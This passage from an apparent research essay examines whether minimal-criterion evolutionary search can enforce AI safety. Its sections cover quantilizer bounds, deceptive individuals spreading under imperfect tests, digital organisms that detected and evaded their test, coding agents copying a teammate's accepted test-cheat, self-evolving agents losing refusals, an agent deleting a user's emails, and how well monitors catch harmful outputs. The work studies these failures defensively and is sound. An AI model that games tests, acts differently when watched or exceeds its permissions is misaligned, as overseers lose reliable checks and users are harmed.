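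*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, for a broad family of methods, true quality changes direction at most once as pressure on the measure increases. Where quality rises and then falls, a fixed pass mark can stop the pressure before the fall, though the designer still has to guess where the turning point is. Progressive minimal criteria novelty search lacks this advantage because its threshold keeps rising with no stopping point.

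A low pass mark does not prevent gaming when cheating is the easiest way to reach it. GenProg, an evolutionary system that repairs faulty software, scored each candidate by the number of tests it passed. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted. A rule that admitted every candidate that passed all the tests would have admitted this one too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly concludes that weaker optimisation does not repair an unreliable signal in language model training.

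### How much harm one round can do

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quantified the protection that limited selection can offer. She proposed the quantilizer, which ranks the actions in some base distribution, such as the actions a person would be likely to take, and chooses at random from the top fraction instead of taking the best. MIRI summarises the proposal in *New paper* (2015) and presents it as a formal version of satisficing.

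Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under a quantilizer that uses the top fraction q. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the key property:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If harm is never negative, multiplying both sides by the harm of each action and adding up gives:

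expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution

Suppose one human action in 1,000 is disastrous. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top-scoring tenth of those actions has at most a 1 in 100 chance of picking a disastrous one, however badly the score is designed. The chance is that high only if every disastrous action falls in that tenth.

The same arithmetic applies to one round of selection by a minimal criterion. If a fraction p of candidates passes and each passing candidate is equally likely to reproduce, no type can be more than 1/p times as common among the parents as among the candidates. A criterion that half the candidates meet can at most double the share of dangerous individuals, while one that only 1 in 1,000 meets could multiply it by up to 1,000. This is a reason to prefer a loose criterion, apart from any effect on diversity.

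The guarantee depends on the base distribution being reasonably safe and on what the score leaves out. Carey shows that it holds when the omitted part of performance can be very bad but not unlimitedly good. Otherwise, human actions could look acceptable on average only because the huge hidden benefits of some offset the huge hidden harm of others, and the top-scoring fraction might contain only the harmful ones.

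Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to travel forward, but its score measured how far it leaned forward, and an agent trained to maximise the score leaned until it fell. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations outperformed the maximising agents on all three tasks. The quantilizer that used the top 1 per cent was clearly better at hopping than plain imitation of the demonstrations, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. With five training runs per method, this is modest evidence, and it supports avoiding maximisation more than it supports choosing from the top-scoring options.

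### What repetition does to the limit

A quantilizer draws each choice from the same base distribution, but in an evolutionary search the individuals that pass become the parents of the next candidates. Each new round therefore applies the limit to a population that selection has already changed. If a fraction p passes in every round, the limit is 1/p after one round and (1/p)ⁿ after n rounds.

In a hypothetical case where p = 0.5, the limit is a factor of 2 after one round, 1,024 after 10, and about a million after 20. If one individual in 10,000 was dangerous at the start, then after 14 rounds the limit would permit the whole population to be dangerous, so it would no longer guarantee anything.

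This is a worst case, and real populations may be far from it. If dangerous and harmless individuals pass equally often, their proportions stay the same throughout the search, apart from chance. But MIRI warned in its summary that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and a long evolutionary search repeats its selection thousands of times.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes selecting among the outputs of a fixed language model from repeatedly revising the model or its instructions against a fixed evaluator. With repeated revision, an exploit can carry over from one version to the next. In a production system that Wahi describes, a mutated prompt used an AI judge's preferred vocabulary and raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. Any later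 version that kept this prompt would also have kept the exploit.

### False passes that breed true

To see how quickly a heritable false pass could take over, suppose that one individual in 10,000 is deceptive at the start and the rest are safe. Deceptive individuals are unsafe but appear safe when tested. Safe individuals pass 50 per cent of the time and deceptive ones 90 per cent. All that pass have the same number of offspring, which are of the same type as their parents. These numbers are invented, like those in the previous illustration.

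In each generation the ratio of deceptive to safe individuals grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. After g generations it is:

(1/9,999) × 1.8ᵍ

| Generation | Deceptive share | Share of all individuals that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 50% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 51% |
| 15 | 40% | 66% |
| 16 | 55% | 72% |
| 20 | 93% | 87% |

Almost nothing seems to change for the first ten generations. Deceptive individuals outnumber safe ones after 16 generations and make up nearly the whole population after 20. A designer who watched only the pass rate would see it rise from 50 to 87 per cent, and might conclude that the population was becoming safer.

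The speed of the takeover depends on the ratio of the two pass rates, so a stricter test can make it faster. If the designer raised the standard until only 5 per cent of safe individuals passed, and 90 per cent of deceptive ones still did, the deceptive individuals would be in the majority after four generations. If 98 per cent of safe individuals and 99 per cent of deceptive ones passed, it would take about 900 generations. A stricter test helps only if it is especially hard for deceptive individuals. If they fail more often than safe ones, they gradually disappear.

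Several things could slow the process in a real search. Mutations might break the deception, a ranking by novelty might give deceptive individuals fewer offspring, or a rare type could die out by luck. If each individual that passes leaves exactly two offspring, a line that begins with one deceptive individual has about an 11 per cent chance of dying out. Otherwise it survives and spreads, and a long search may produce such an individual many times.

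### Drift towards types that are hard to break

Even with a perfect test, viable individuals whose mutated offspring usually pass leave more descendants in the long run, as in the queues of MCC. Van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen calculated the size of this effect in *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (1999).

They treat the viable types as points in a network, with a line between two types if a single mutation can turn one into the other. Every type in the network is equally fit, and types outside it have almost no offspring. Let P(s) be the share of the viable population that belongs to type s, and let d be the average number of viable neighbours that a member of that population has. Once the shares stop changing, every type satisfies:

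d × P(s) = the sum of P(t) over all viable neighbours t of s

The value d is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which types are neighbours, and the shares are the matching eigenvector. If the population is large enough, d and the shares don't depend on the strength of selection or the mutation rate.

A star with one hub and four leaves is small enough to solve by hand. The hub has four viable neighbours, and each leaf has one, the hub. The shares of the population that satisfy the equation are one third for the hub and one sixth for each leaf, with d = 2. For the hub, 2 × 1/3 = 4 × 1/6, and for a leaf, 2 × 1/6 = 1/3. If all five types were equally common, the average number of viable neighbours would be (4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 1.6. With these shares it is 2, although the hub passes the test no more easily than a leaf does.

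Van Nimwegen and colleagues checked the theory with simulated 18-letter RNA molecules that reproduced well only if they folded into a particular shape. They found a connected network of 51,028 sequences that folded into that shape. These sequences had 12.0 viable neighbours on average, and the theory predicted that an evolving population would reach an average of about 15.7. The population reached that average whether it started from a sequence with 5 viable neighbours or one with 24.

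The effect disappears in small populations that rarely mutate. When the population size multiplied by the mutation rate is far below 1, nearly every individual is identical, and the population is equally likely to be anywhere on the network. The effect reached full strength in the simulations when that product was about 500. A population of 500 in which every offspring carries a mutation would be at about that level, so the result could matter for ordinary evolutionary searches. *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (2007) extends the prediction to proteins, and *The Effect of Recombination on the Neutral Evolution of Genetic Robustness* (2008) finds that recombination concentrates a population even more in the well-connected regions.

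Passing by a wide margin can still bring an advantage. Suppose a robot must cover 3 metres and a typical harmful mutation shortens its distance by 1 metre. Many offspring of a robot that covers 3.2 metres will fail, whereas nearly all the offspring of one that covers 10 metres will pass. The better robot isn't chosen as a parent more often, but it leaves more descendants that pass. This pressure fades once almost all offspring pass, so it doesn't keep pushing robots to travel farther.

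The drift moves the population away from designs that are one mutation from failure, which is useful if the test is sound. But if the test has a flaw, the drift favours exploits that are hard to break. For example, the program that returned an empty list skipped the sorting code, so further mutations to that code could hardly have made it fail.

### Whether novelty pulls towards the edge

Selection for novelty could work against this drift. Failures in MCNS don't count as close neighbours, so an individual at the edge of the viable set has close neighbours only on its inner side. Suppose the viable part of a corridor runs from 0 to 10 metres, and earlier robots have stopped at every whole metre from 1 to 9. With k = 2, a robot that stops at 5.5 metres is half a metre from each of its nearest neighbours and scores 0.5. A robot that stops at 9.9 metres is 0.9 and 1.9 metres from its own and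 scores 1.4. The robot at the edge is therefore more likely to become a parent, although a slight change could carry its offspring past the limit. Its advantage shrinks as the archive fills with robots that stopped near the end.

A noisy test makes many of its mistakes near the pass mark, where an individual that falls just short needs only a small error in its favour to pass.

*Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* offers indirect evidence on whether populations gather there. It compared several selection rules in bounded spaces, including a walled maze and an arena where a robot arm pushed a ball. Under novelty search, offspring behaved very differently from their parents. This continued long after the population had reached the boundaries, because selection kept sending it back to areas that had become relatively sparse. Under random selection, offspring behaved much like their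 parents. A third rule, which rewarded only distance from the area already explored, drove the population to the border and held it there, and the individuals lost much of their capacity to produce varied offspring.

On this evidence, novelty search spreads a population out rather than piling it up at the edge. But the boundaries in these experiments were physical, and a robot that ran into a wall could still reproduce, whereas one that fails a minimal criterion cannot. If the viable region were small, parents whose offspring land far away would lose many of them to the criterion, and the drift towards robust types might then be stronger than selection for novelty. The same paper mentions studies of two-legged walking and of mazes with narrow corridors in which novelty search produced less adaptable individuals than a fitness function did, and suggests that solutions there were too fragile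 for such large jumps. *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search* (2023) also warns that always taking the most novel individuals might reduce diversity in the long run. The balance between the two pressures probably varies by domain.

### Organisms that behaved differently when tested

The false passes described so far were lucky accidents that selection preserved, but a population can also evolve a response to the test itself. Lehman and colleagues recount an example from Charles Ofria, who was studying how digital organisms coped with high mutation rates. The organisms were self-copying computer programs, of the kind found in the artificial world Avida, and they could run faster by performing certain tasks. Ofria wanted to keep them from also evolving to replicate faster.

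He therefore added a pass/fail rule. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, put the mutant in an isolated test environment and measured how fast it replicated. The system removed any mutant that replicated faster than its parent and let the others stay. Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise.

The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they recognised them. They therefore passed the test, then replicated quickly in the main environment. Ofria changed the test to draw its inputs from the same random distribution as the main environment. This helped, but the organisms then evolved to perform the profitable tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing. The test also ran only when a mutation occurred, so a fast organism that had passed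 once could presumably copy itself exactly without being tested again.

Ofria finally succeeded when he stopped relying on a separate test. He instead tracked replication rates along each lineage in the main environment and removed any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors.

Ofria's rule gave organisms no extra reward for passing by a wide margin, so the usual argument for thresholds applied, but the organisms still got around the rule because fast replication remained valuable outside the test. Ofria's system was therefore not a search by minimal criterion alone, which makes it weaker evidence against a method such as MCC, where no separate reward favours what the test forbids. The system is more like the Darwin Gödel Machine, where a safety test at the entrance would face the same problem if an unsafe change raised an agent's coding score.

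### When an accepted cheat spreads by imitation

The organisms needed many generations to find and spread their trick, but AI agents that read one another's work can copy one in a single step. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of which ran on one OpenAI model.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so no correct program could meet the criterion of passing them all. The instructions prohibited special tricks to pass the tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for example by writing code that returned the test's wrong answer.

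Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions, and 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which announced the pass mark by saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence.

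When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. These agents could gain only the same acceptance their teammate had received, not a higher score.

Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped it from spreading. In one experiment an AI reviewer read each submission and approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. A note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Evolutionary searches normally discard whatever fails so that it has no offspring, but later agents may still learn a method from a failure if they can read it.

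Vaid also placed a single persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and nothing was labelled. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11 per cent in the round after the cheat appeared to 30 per cent three rounds later. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating at 12 per cent after three rounds. In smaller teams, a warning also worked well if it came before the cheat had been accepted, but once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

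The habit was less durable than an inherited trait. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those who started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. No model's weights changed in any of these experiments, so they are evidence about imitation, not reproduction.

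The models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The tasks were all programming problems with one bad test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they don't show how often such a chain would start in ordinary use. At least one has started without a planted cheat, in a swarm of research agents at Google DeepMind. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, an automatic checker accepted false proofs into a shared library, where other agents found them while looking for good techniques.

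## Could a minimal criterion encode safety?

Two papers come closest to proposing a safety criterion, which would let only acceptably safe individuals reproduce. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman ask in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) whether it is possible to constrain an open-ended search so that its products are safe. Lehman also helped invent the minimal criterion. Sheth and colleagues suggest building safety constraints into MCC.

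### What the designer wants and what the agents want

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish between the ideal objective, explicit incentives and agent incentives. The ideal objective is what the experimenter wants, which normally includes causing no harm even if nobody writes that down. Explicit incentives are what the algorithm selects for. Agent incentives are what the evolved agents pursue, if they can learn. Biological evolution selects for survival and reproduction, but humans pursue food, sex and many other things. Hunger kept our ancestors alive, but in rich countries more people now die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation.

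In an ordinary search, the explicit incentive is nearly always a direct translation of the ideal objective, such as accuracy for a system that sorts images. In an open-ended search, it is closer to a guess about which conditions will produce something worthwhile. A designer who runs MCC to get versatile robots is guessing that coevolving robots with mazes will produce them.

A safety criterion would turn one part of the ideal objective into an explicit incentive. It would not determine the agent incentives, because a test measures only what an agent does. Suppose every hazard in the test is red. An agent that avoids red things and an agent that avoids dangerous things will both pass, but only the second will avoid a blue hazard later.

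Ecoffet and colleagues don't think a gap between the search's incentives and the agents' own is always bad. They argue that nearly everything of moral worth in human life exists because people went beyond the drive to reproduce, and that evolved agents might do something similar. But this ability could also undermine a safety criterion, because an agent that can outgrow the incentives that produced it might also outgrow whatever disposition let it pass the safety test.

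### How a safe verdict lapses

Sheth and colleagues define safety through estimated risk. Let h(A) be the harm that a product A causes, and let Mₜ be what an observer has learned by time t. The estimated risk is the harm the observer expects:

Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ]

A is acceptably safe at time t if Rₜ(A) ≤ ε, where ε is the chosen limit. If the observer thinks A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 100 units of harm and will otherwise cause none, the estimated risk is 0.1. A passes if the limit is 0.2 and fails if it is 0.05.

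Certification lapses when an earlier product A′ is within the limit and a later product A* is not:

Rₜ(A′) ≤ ε but Rₜ(A*) > ε

This alone would do little damage to a search with a safety criterion, because the search tests every new individual and would reject A*. A more serious failure occurs when the estimate stays low while the real harm rises. The formula doesn't describe that case, since both estimates are based on what the observer knew at time t, and the observer can already see any risk that pushes an estimate over the limit.

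Open-ended search raises the chance of the more serious failure because its later products become increasingly hard to predict from the earlier ones. A risk estimator trained on the first thousand products and never retrained would be applied to products less and less like its training data.

Judging an existing product is easier than predicting one, though. Someone who could not have predicted a new kind of walking robot can still see whether it has left the test area. A safety test therefore becomes outdated more slowly if it measures something that keeps its meaning as the products change.

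### A suggestion without a design

Sheth and colleagues make the suggestion about MCC in one sentence. They don't specify how to measure safety, how strict the constraint should be, or whether it would apply to the agents, their environments or both. No published experiment appears to have tested a safety criterion in MCC.

The simplest design could eliminate the hazards it is meant to test. Suppose the mazes contain pits, and an agent succeeds only if it reaches the exit without falling into one. Agents that fall in would have no offspring, but a maze whose pits catch every current agent would also have none, because it fails its own criterion. A child maze would usually pass if it had one pit fewer than its parent, but often fail if it had one more. Over many generations, the mazes could lose their pits and the agents their ability to avoid them, while every agent continued to pass. MCC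 keeps its tests within the agents' abilities, which helps agents learn to solve mazes but undermines safety testing.

The fixed second test suggested earlier for MCC would prevent this. To reproduce, an agent would also have to get safely through a set of dangerous mazes kept outside the evolving populations. These mazes can't become easier, but the only hazards they cover are those the designer thought of, and the evolving mazes may produce other hazards.

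MCC also never retests an agent that has joined the queue. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that modify themselves, argues for checking a change before the system keeps it and again when the system reuses the changed part.

### The unsafe candidate has already run

A minimal criterion can stop a candidate from reproducing, but not from being evaluated. Testing whether a robot falls down the stairs, for example, involves letting it walk near them. This doesn't matter in a simulated maze, but evaluation may be the most dangerous step for a physical robot or a software agent with access to somebody's email.

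Lehman and Stanley allowed up to 500,000 evaluations in each of their maze runs. Suppose 1 per cent of the candidates in a search of that size are unsafe, and the safety test catches 99 per cent of them. Then 5,000 unsafe candidates run, and 50 pass. Even with a perfect test, which would pass none of them, all 5,000 would still run. The figure of 50 is also optimistic, because unsafe candidates that pass can reproduce and raise the unsafe share. If the test also wrongly fails 1 per cent of safe candidates, it rejects 4,950 of them, the same as the number of unsafe candidates it catches.

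Ecoffet and colleagues call the harder problem selective discovery, which means finding good solutions without ever evaluating catastrophic ones. They propose two benchmarks. One uses MAP-Elites, an algorithm that divides possible solutions into niches and keeps the best one found in each. The search would have to do well in a given list of niches without ever finding a high-scoring solution in any niche on a second list. The other, simpler benchmark would require novelty search to discover as many different behaviours as possible without evaluating any controller that crashes into a wall.

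That standard is strict. For at least a 50% chance of completing 500,000 evaluations without a catastrophe, each candidate's chance of causing one must be no more than about 1.4 in a million.

A minimal criterion can help a little, because the offspring of safe parents are probably safe more often than random candidates. But even if only five in 100 candidates failed, as in Liapis and colleagues' final populations of game maps, a long run would include thousands of failures.

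### Simulation, sandboxes and checks before execution

The usual remedy is to evaluate candidates in a simulation, where a fall does no damage. The danger then comes when an individual leaves the simulation, and Ecoffet and colleagues expect many of the near-term risks of open-ended search to arise at that point. They suggest an inexpensive way to study the problem: evolve agents in one simulator and test them in a second, more accurate one. For POET's obstacle courses, a researcher could create the second version by changing some of the physical constants. Agents that behave safely in the first version and unsafely in the second show how much the safety judgment depended on details of the simulator.

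A sandbox lets real software run but limits what it can reach. The Darwin Gödel Machine evaluates its coding agents this way. A sandbox works best when the harm would occur inside it, such as a deleted file, and is less informative about harm that depends on other people or outside systems. Evolving programs can also come to behave differently in an isolated test, as Ofria's digital organisms did.

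A third approach predicts the outcome before running a candidate. In safe exploration, the study of how systems can learn without dangerous trials, an algorithm may estimate both the likely result and its uncertainty, and run the candidate only if even the pessimistic estimate is acceptable. Suppose a robot's foot may hit the ground with a force of at most 80 newtons. A gait with a predicted force of 60 newtons, give or take 10, would be allowed, but one with a predicted force of 60, give or take 30, would be rejected because the force could reach 90.

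This keeps the search near behaviours that are already understood. Sheth and colleagues similarly suggest limiting exploration to a neighbourhood around known safe behaviours. Novelty search instead favours the candidates least like earlier ones, for which predictions are usually worst.

Shielding blocks dangerous actions while the candidate is running. This prevents harm but makes the evaluation harder to interpret. A robot that heads for the stairs 20 times and is held back each time finishes its run unharmed. A designer who wants the criterion to judge the robot without its shield could count every intervention as a failure.

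These methods can be combined with a minimal criterion. If a prediction stopped 90 per cent of the 5,000 unsafe candidates, 500 would run. If the later test's errors were independent of the prediction's, it would pass only 5 of those. But if both missed the same candidates, all 50 of the original false passes could still get through.

### Robots that had to stay inside a zone

Robotics researchers have tried predictive checks with quality-diversity algorithms, the family that includes MAP-Elites. In *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity*, Lim, Reichenbach and Cully (2022) wanted a six-legged robot to learn many ways of walking without a person carrying it back to the start after each attempt. A learned model predicts where each new gait would take the robot, and the algorithm runs only gaits predicted to be safe.

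The algorithm measures the robot's margin of safety at a position s as:

margin(s) = (d(s) − β) / (d_max − β)

Here d(s) is the distance to the nearest unsafe position, d_max is the largest such distance so far, and β is a buffer. The loosest rule accepts any gait with a predicted margin above zero. A stricter one requires the predicted new position s′ to satisfy:

margin(s′) > margin(s) × (1 − margin(s))

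The robot's margin must stay above 0.09 whether it starts at 0.9 or 0.1, so a robot starting at 0.1 may give up almost nothing.

Under either rule, a gait that is acceptable in the middle of the zone may be unacceptable near the edge, because the danger depends on where the robot is as well as how it walks. A minimal criterion that permanently labelled each gait safe or unsafe would not account for the robot's position.

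Smith, Lim and colleagues (2023) tried the method on a real four-legged robot in *Quality-Diversity Optimisation on a Physical Robot Through Dynamics-Aware and Reset-Free Learning*. The robot explored inside a circle of radius 0.5 metres. If it strayed into the surrounding ring, a recovery policy chose a known gait to bring it back. If it went more than 0.75 metres from the centre, the run ended. Each version of the algorithm had four runs of up to two hours.

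Without a recovery policy, the robot tried only about 100 gaits on average before it left the ring, and adding predictions delayed its exit only slightly. With recovery but no predictions, it tried about 1,400 gaits. With both, it tried about 600, because training the model and making predictions took time. The two versions with recovery found similarly good collections of gaits.

In this experiment, being able to return from a bad step did far more to keep the robot in bounds than trying to predict one. Predictions still reduced the number of trials, which is valuable when any trial might damage the robot. But recovery helps only with mistakes that the system can undo. It also depended on diversity, since the robot needed gaits that led in many directions to get back.

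The researchers limited how far each joint could move so that the legs could not hit the body. If the encoding can't express an unsafe candidate, the search doesn't need to test for it. The first ten gaits in each run were random because the model had no data yet, and in one run the robot walked out of the permitted area during this phase. A search that learns what is safe from experience has to try its first candidates without that knowledge, which is another reason to start from a safe seed.

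*Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors* (2016) set a limit on contact forces while a damaged simulated humanoid learned to crawl. For every kind of damage, the method found faster safe crawls than the two methods it was compared with. It still made 14 unsafe attempts with one kind of damage and fewer than 10 with each of the other three. All of these robot experiments also rewarded performance, so they are evidence about safety limits on a search but only indirect evidence about a search with no other goal.

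### Testing for things nobody has imagined

A safety criterion could forbid certain states, require certain abilities, or limit estimated risk. These options differ in how well they would work in unexpected cases.

A minimal criterion could exclude forbidden outcomes, such as leaving a zone or deleting files outside a folder. Because it checks only the outcome, it can catch new ways of reaching a listed outcome, but it can't catch a bad outcome that nobody listed.

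Requiring an ability, such as stopping on command, takes less foresight because the designer needs to know only that stopping would help. In the two-goal maze, MCNS preserved one ability while others developed, though only a simple skill. It is harder to test an ability under the conditions where it will matter. Sheth and colleagues recount a report about OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. One user's agent began deleting the user's emails after its memory filled up and the software condensed it, dropping an instruction to ask for confirmation first. The user could not stop it remotely. A short test would probably have missed the problem, because the instruction would still have been in memory.

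An alternative is to put the stop mechanism where evolution cannot change it. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent that develops its own program under a separate supervisor. An emergency command stops all the agent's processes before the agent can handle the message, and the supervisor can also replace the agent or restore an earlier version. No mutation of the agent can remove the ability to stop it. Where this separation is possible, it seems safer than testing for obedience, although an operator still has to notice the harm in time.

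Of these criteria, only a limit on estimated risk could flag a harm nobody had listed, but its weakness is the estimator. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) describes a "verifier gap" in open-ended AI, where the value of a new concept may be impossible to measure at first because the tasks that would demonstrate it don't exist yet. The paper is about recognising good ideas, but harm can be delayed in the same way. A program that combines a person's calendar and medical records might be harmless until a later agent in the same population gains the ability to send email.

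Required abilities therefore seem more dependable than risk estimates for handling unforeseen dangers, and a list of forbidden states is a useful minimum. A designer could require all three, but this would reject more candidates.

### Safe individuals, unsafe population

Even a perfect test of individuals might not make the population safe. Sheth and colleagues warn that individually well-aligned components can interact in ways that are harmful overall. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They automatically optimized a coding agent's workflow over 20 rounds, judging it only on ordinary programming problems. The winning workflow generated three independent answers to each request and then settled on a final one. The agent's refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 36.3 per cent to 5.6 per cent.

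Simple probability accounts for most of this drop. If each answer is a refusal 36.3 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three are refusals only 4.8 per cent of the time (0.363³). A final step that always chose a real answer over a refusal would produce nearly the observed result without any single answer becoming less safe, and a safety test applied to each answer separately would miss the change. The workflow may have changed in other ways, but Shao and colleagues found that the final step chose more detailed and more harmful answers.

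Agents can also influence one another, as they did when Vaid's agents copied a teammate's accepted cheat. A designer could respond by testing groups, but would then have to decide which members of a failed group to bar from reproducing. Suppose one individual in 100 is harmful and the search tests groups of ten. About 10 per cent of groups will contain a harmful member, and if the search discards all of those groups, roughly nine in ten of the discarded individuals will be harmless. If the harm comes from a combination of members, there may be no single member responsible for it.

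### Safety loss in self-evolving agents

Since 2025, several groups have measured how safety changes in AI agents that improve themselves after deployment by rewriting their memories, tools, instructions or weights. These agents usually keep any change that helps with their tasks and have no safety criterion, so they show what such a criterion would have to prevent.

Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on a large Qwen model draw lessons from three rounds of software problems. Before this, the agent refused 99.4 per cent of harmful coding requests. With the lessons in its prompt, it refused 54.4 per cent, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. Safety sometimes declined suddenly. A simulated customer service agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and began using refunds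 to get good ratings.

Agents can become less safe even when the lessons they store contain nothing harmful. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave seven language models memories from harmless tasks only, and all seven became less safe on all three benchmarks. GPT-4o, for example, carried out 50 per cent of harmful browser tasks, up from 37 per cent. In a second experiment, where the agents kept adding memories as they worked, the figure was 51 per cent. It was only 38 per cent when the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, so longer prompts did not cause the increase. The memories all showed how to complete a task, and none showed when to refuse one.

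Each of those memories would have passed a safety criterion applied to it alone. The danger appeared only when an agent used them, and it grew as the agent retrieved more of them at once. To detect the danger, the search would have to test the whole agent after each change, on tasks unlike the ones that produced the change.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared self-evolving personal assistants with copies that could not change. An automated procedure searched for tasks on which the evolved assistant failed a safety test and its copy did not. Over all the tasks it tried, which were chosen to provoke failures, the evolved assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 per cent) and the copies failed 833 (24 per cent). The paper also reports that the evolved assistants failed 43.9 per cent of 720 safety tests and the copies failed none, but this exaggerates the ordinary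 risk because the search had selected for that difference. One assistant had written itself a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default.

Attempts to fix this have only partly worked. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4. Zhao and colleagues found that memories of refusing harmful tasks made agents safer but also made them refuse harmless tasks.

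*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends putting security checks into the selection of candidates, so that a system never accepts an unsafe shortcut. This is in effect a safety criterion. How well it would work depends on the checks, and a monitor that Das and colleagues built gives some idea of how good they currently are. The monitor read the agents' written reasoning and caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs, while wrongly flagging 11 of 113 safe ones. It did worst when agents had changed their tools, catching 55 per cent of the harmful outputs, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the tool.

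If a test with those overall error rates replaced the 99 per cent test in the earlier example, about 1,460 of the 5,000 unsafe candidates would pass instead of 50. The test would also reject about 48,000 safe ones.

### Speed, novelty and safety

Better testing takes time. Sheth and colleagues describe an "impossible triangle" of speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two makes the third worse. Their example is OpenClaw, which reportedly gained 300,000 users within 60 days while its public library grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the library. This is only one example of safety lagging behind rapid growth, so it doesn't establish that the trade-off is unavoidable.

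The triangle does not hold as a strict rule, because a badly organised search can improve on all three counts at once, for example if it stops evaluating candidates in a region that is both dangerous and useless. In Lehman and Stanley's open maze, a criterion that kept robots inside the walls made the search more successful as well as more restricted.

Speed and safety still conflict once a search has no such waste to remove. To be 95 per cent confident that an individual fails less than once in 1,000 trials, a tester needs about 3,000 consecutive trials without a failure. Testing 500,000 candidates to that standard would take up to 1.5 billion trials, or more than 47 years on a single machine at one second per trial. A designer can run trials in parallel, drop most candidates after their first failure, or accept weaker evidence. Sheth and colleagues think the right balance depends on the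 use, with more freedom for art and games than for drug discovery or robotics.

### Whether such a search can be constrained at all

Some researchers doubt that any constraint would hold. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that the rules a designer sets at the start are so far removed from what the search eventually produces that the effects of changing them may be impossible to predict. Attempts to manage ecosystems are a discouraging precedent. For example, people released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, but the toads did great damage without affecting the pest.

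*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a society of AI agents cannot both keep evolving in complete isolation and stay as safe as it began, because information about safety constraints inevitably decays in a closed loop.

Ecoffet and colleagues also offer encouraging evidence that the products of an open-ended process can respond well to deliberate selection. Breeders turned wolves into friendly dogs and produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. Ecoffet and colleagues propose measuring how predictable an open-ended search is by stopping it partway, making copies, and letting the copies continue with different random numbers. If the copies produce similar results, a designer has some hope of steering the outcome. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, reviewing their paper in the Alignment Newsletter's *Newsletter #115*, expected safety work on open-ended search to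 look much like safety work on other powerful AI, with harder problems of the same kind.

Sheth and colleagues also address sceptics who say that constraints will be either ineffective or so restrictive that they defeat the purpose of the search. They argue that studying the risks early can preserve the benefits and avoid a regulatory overreaction. That is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't show that the constraints would work.

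Part of the sceptical argument doesn't apply to a minimal criterion. The designer only has to recognise an unsafe product when one appears, not predict what the search will produce. A test maintained from outside also brings information about safety into the population in every generation, so the population is no longer isolated as *The Devil Behind Moltbook* assumes. The paper recommends outside feedback and oversight. But the population must not be able to alter the test, or it becomes isolated again.

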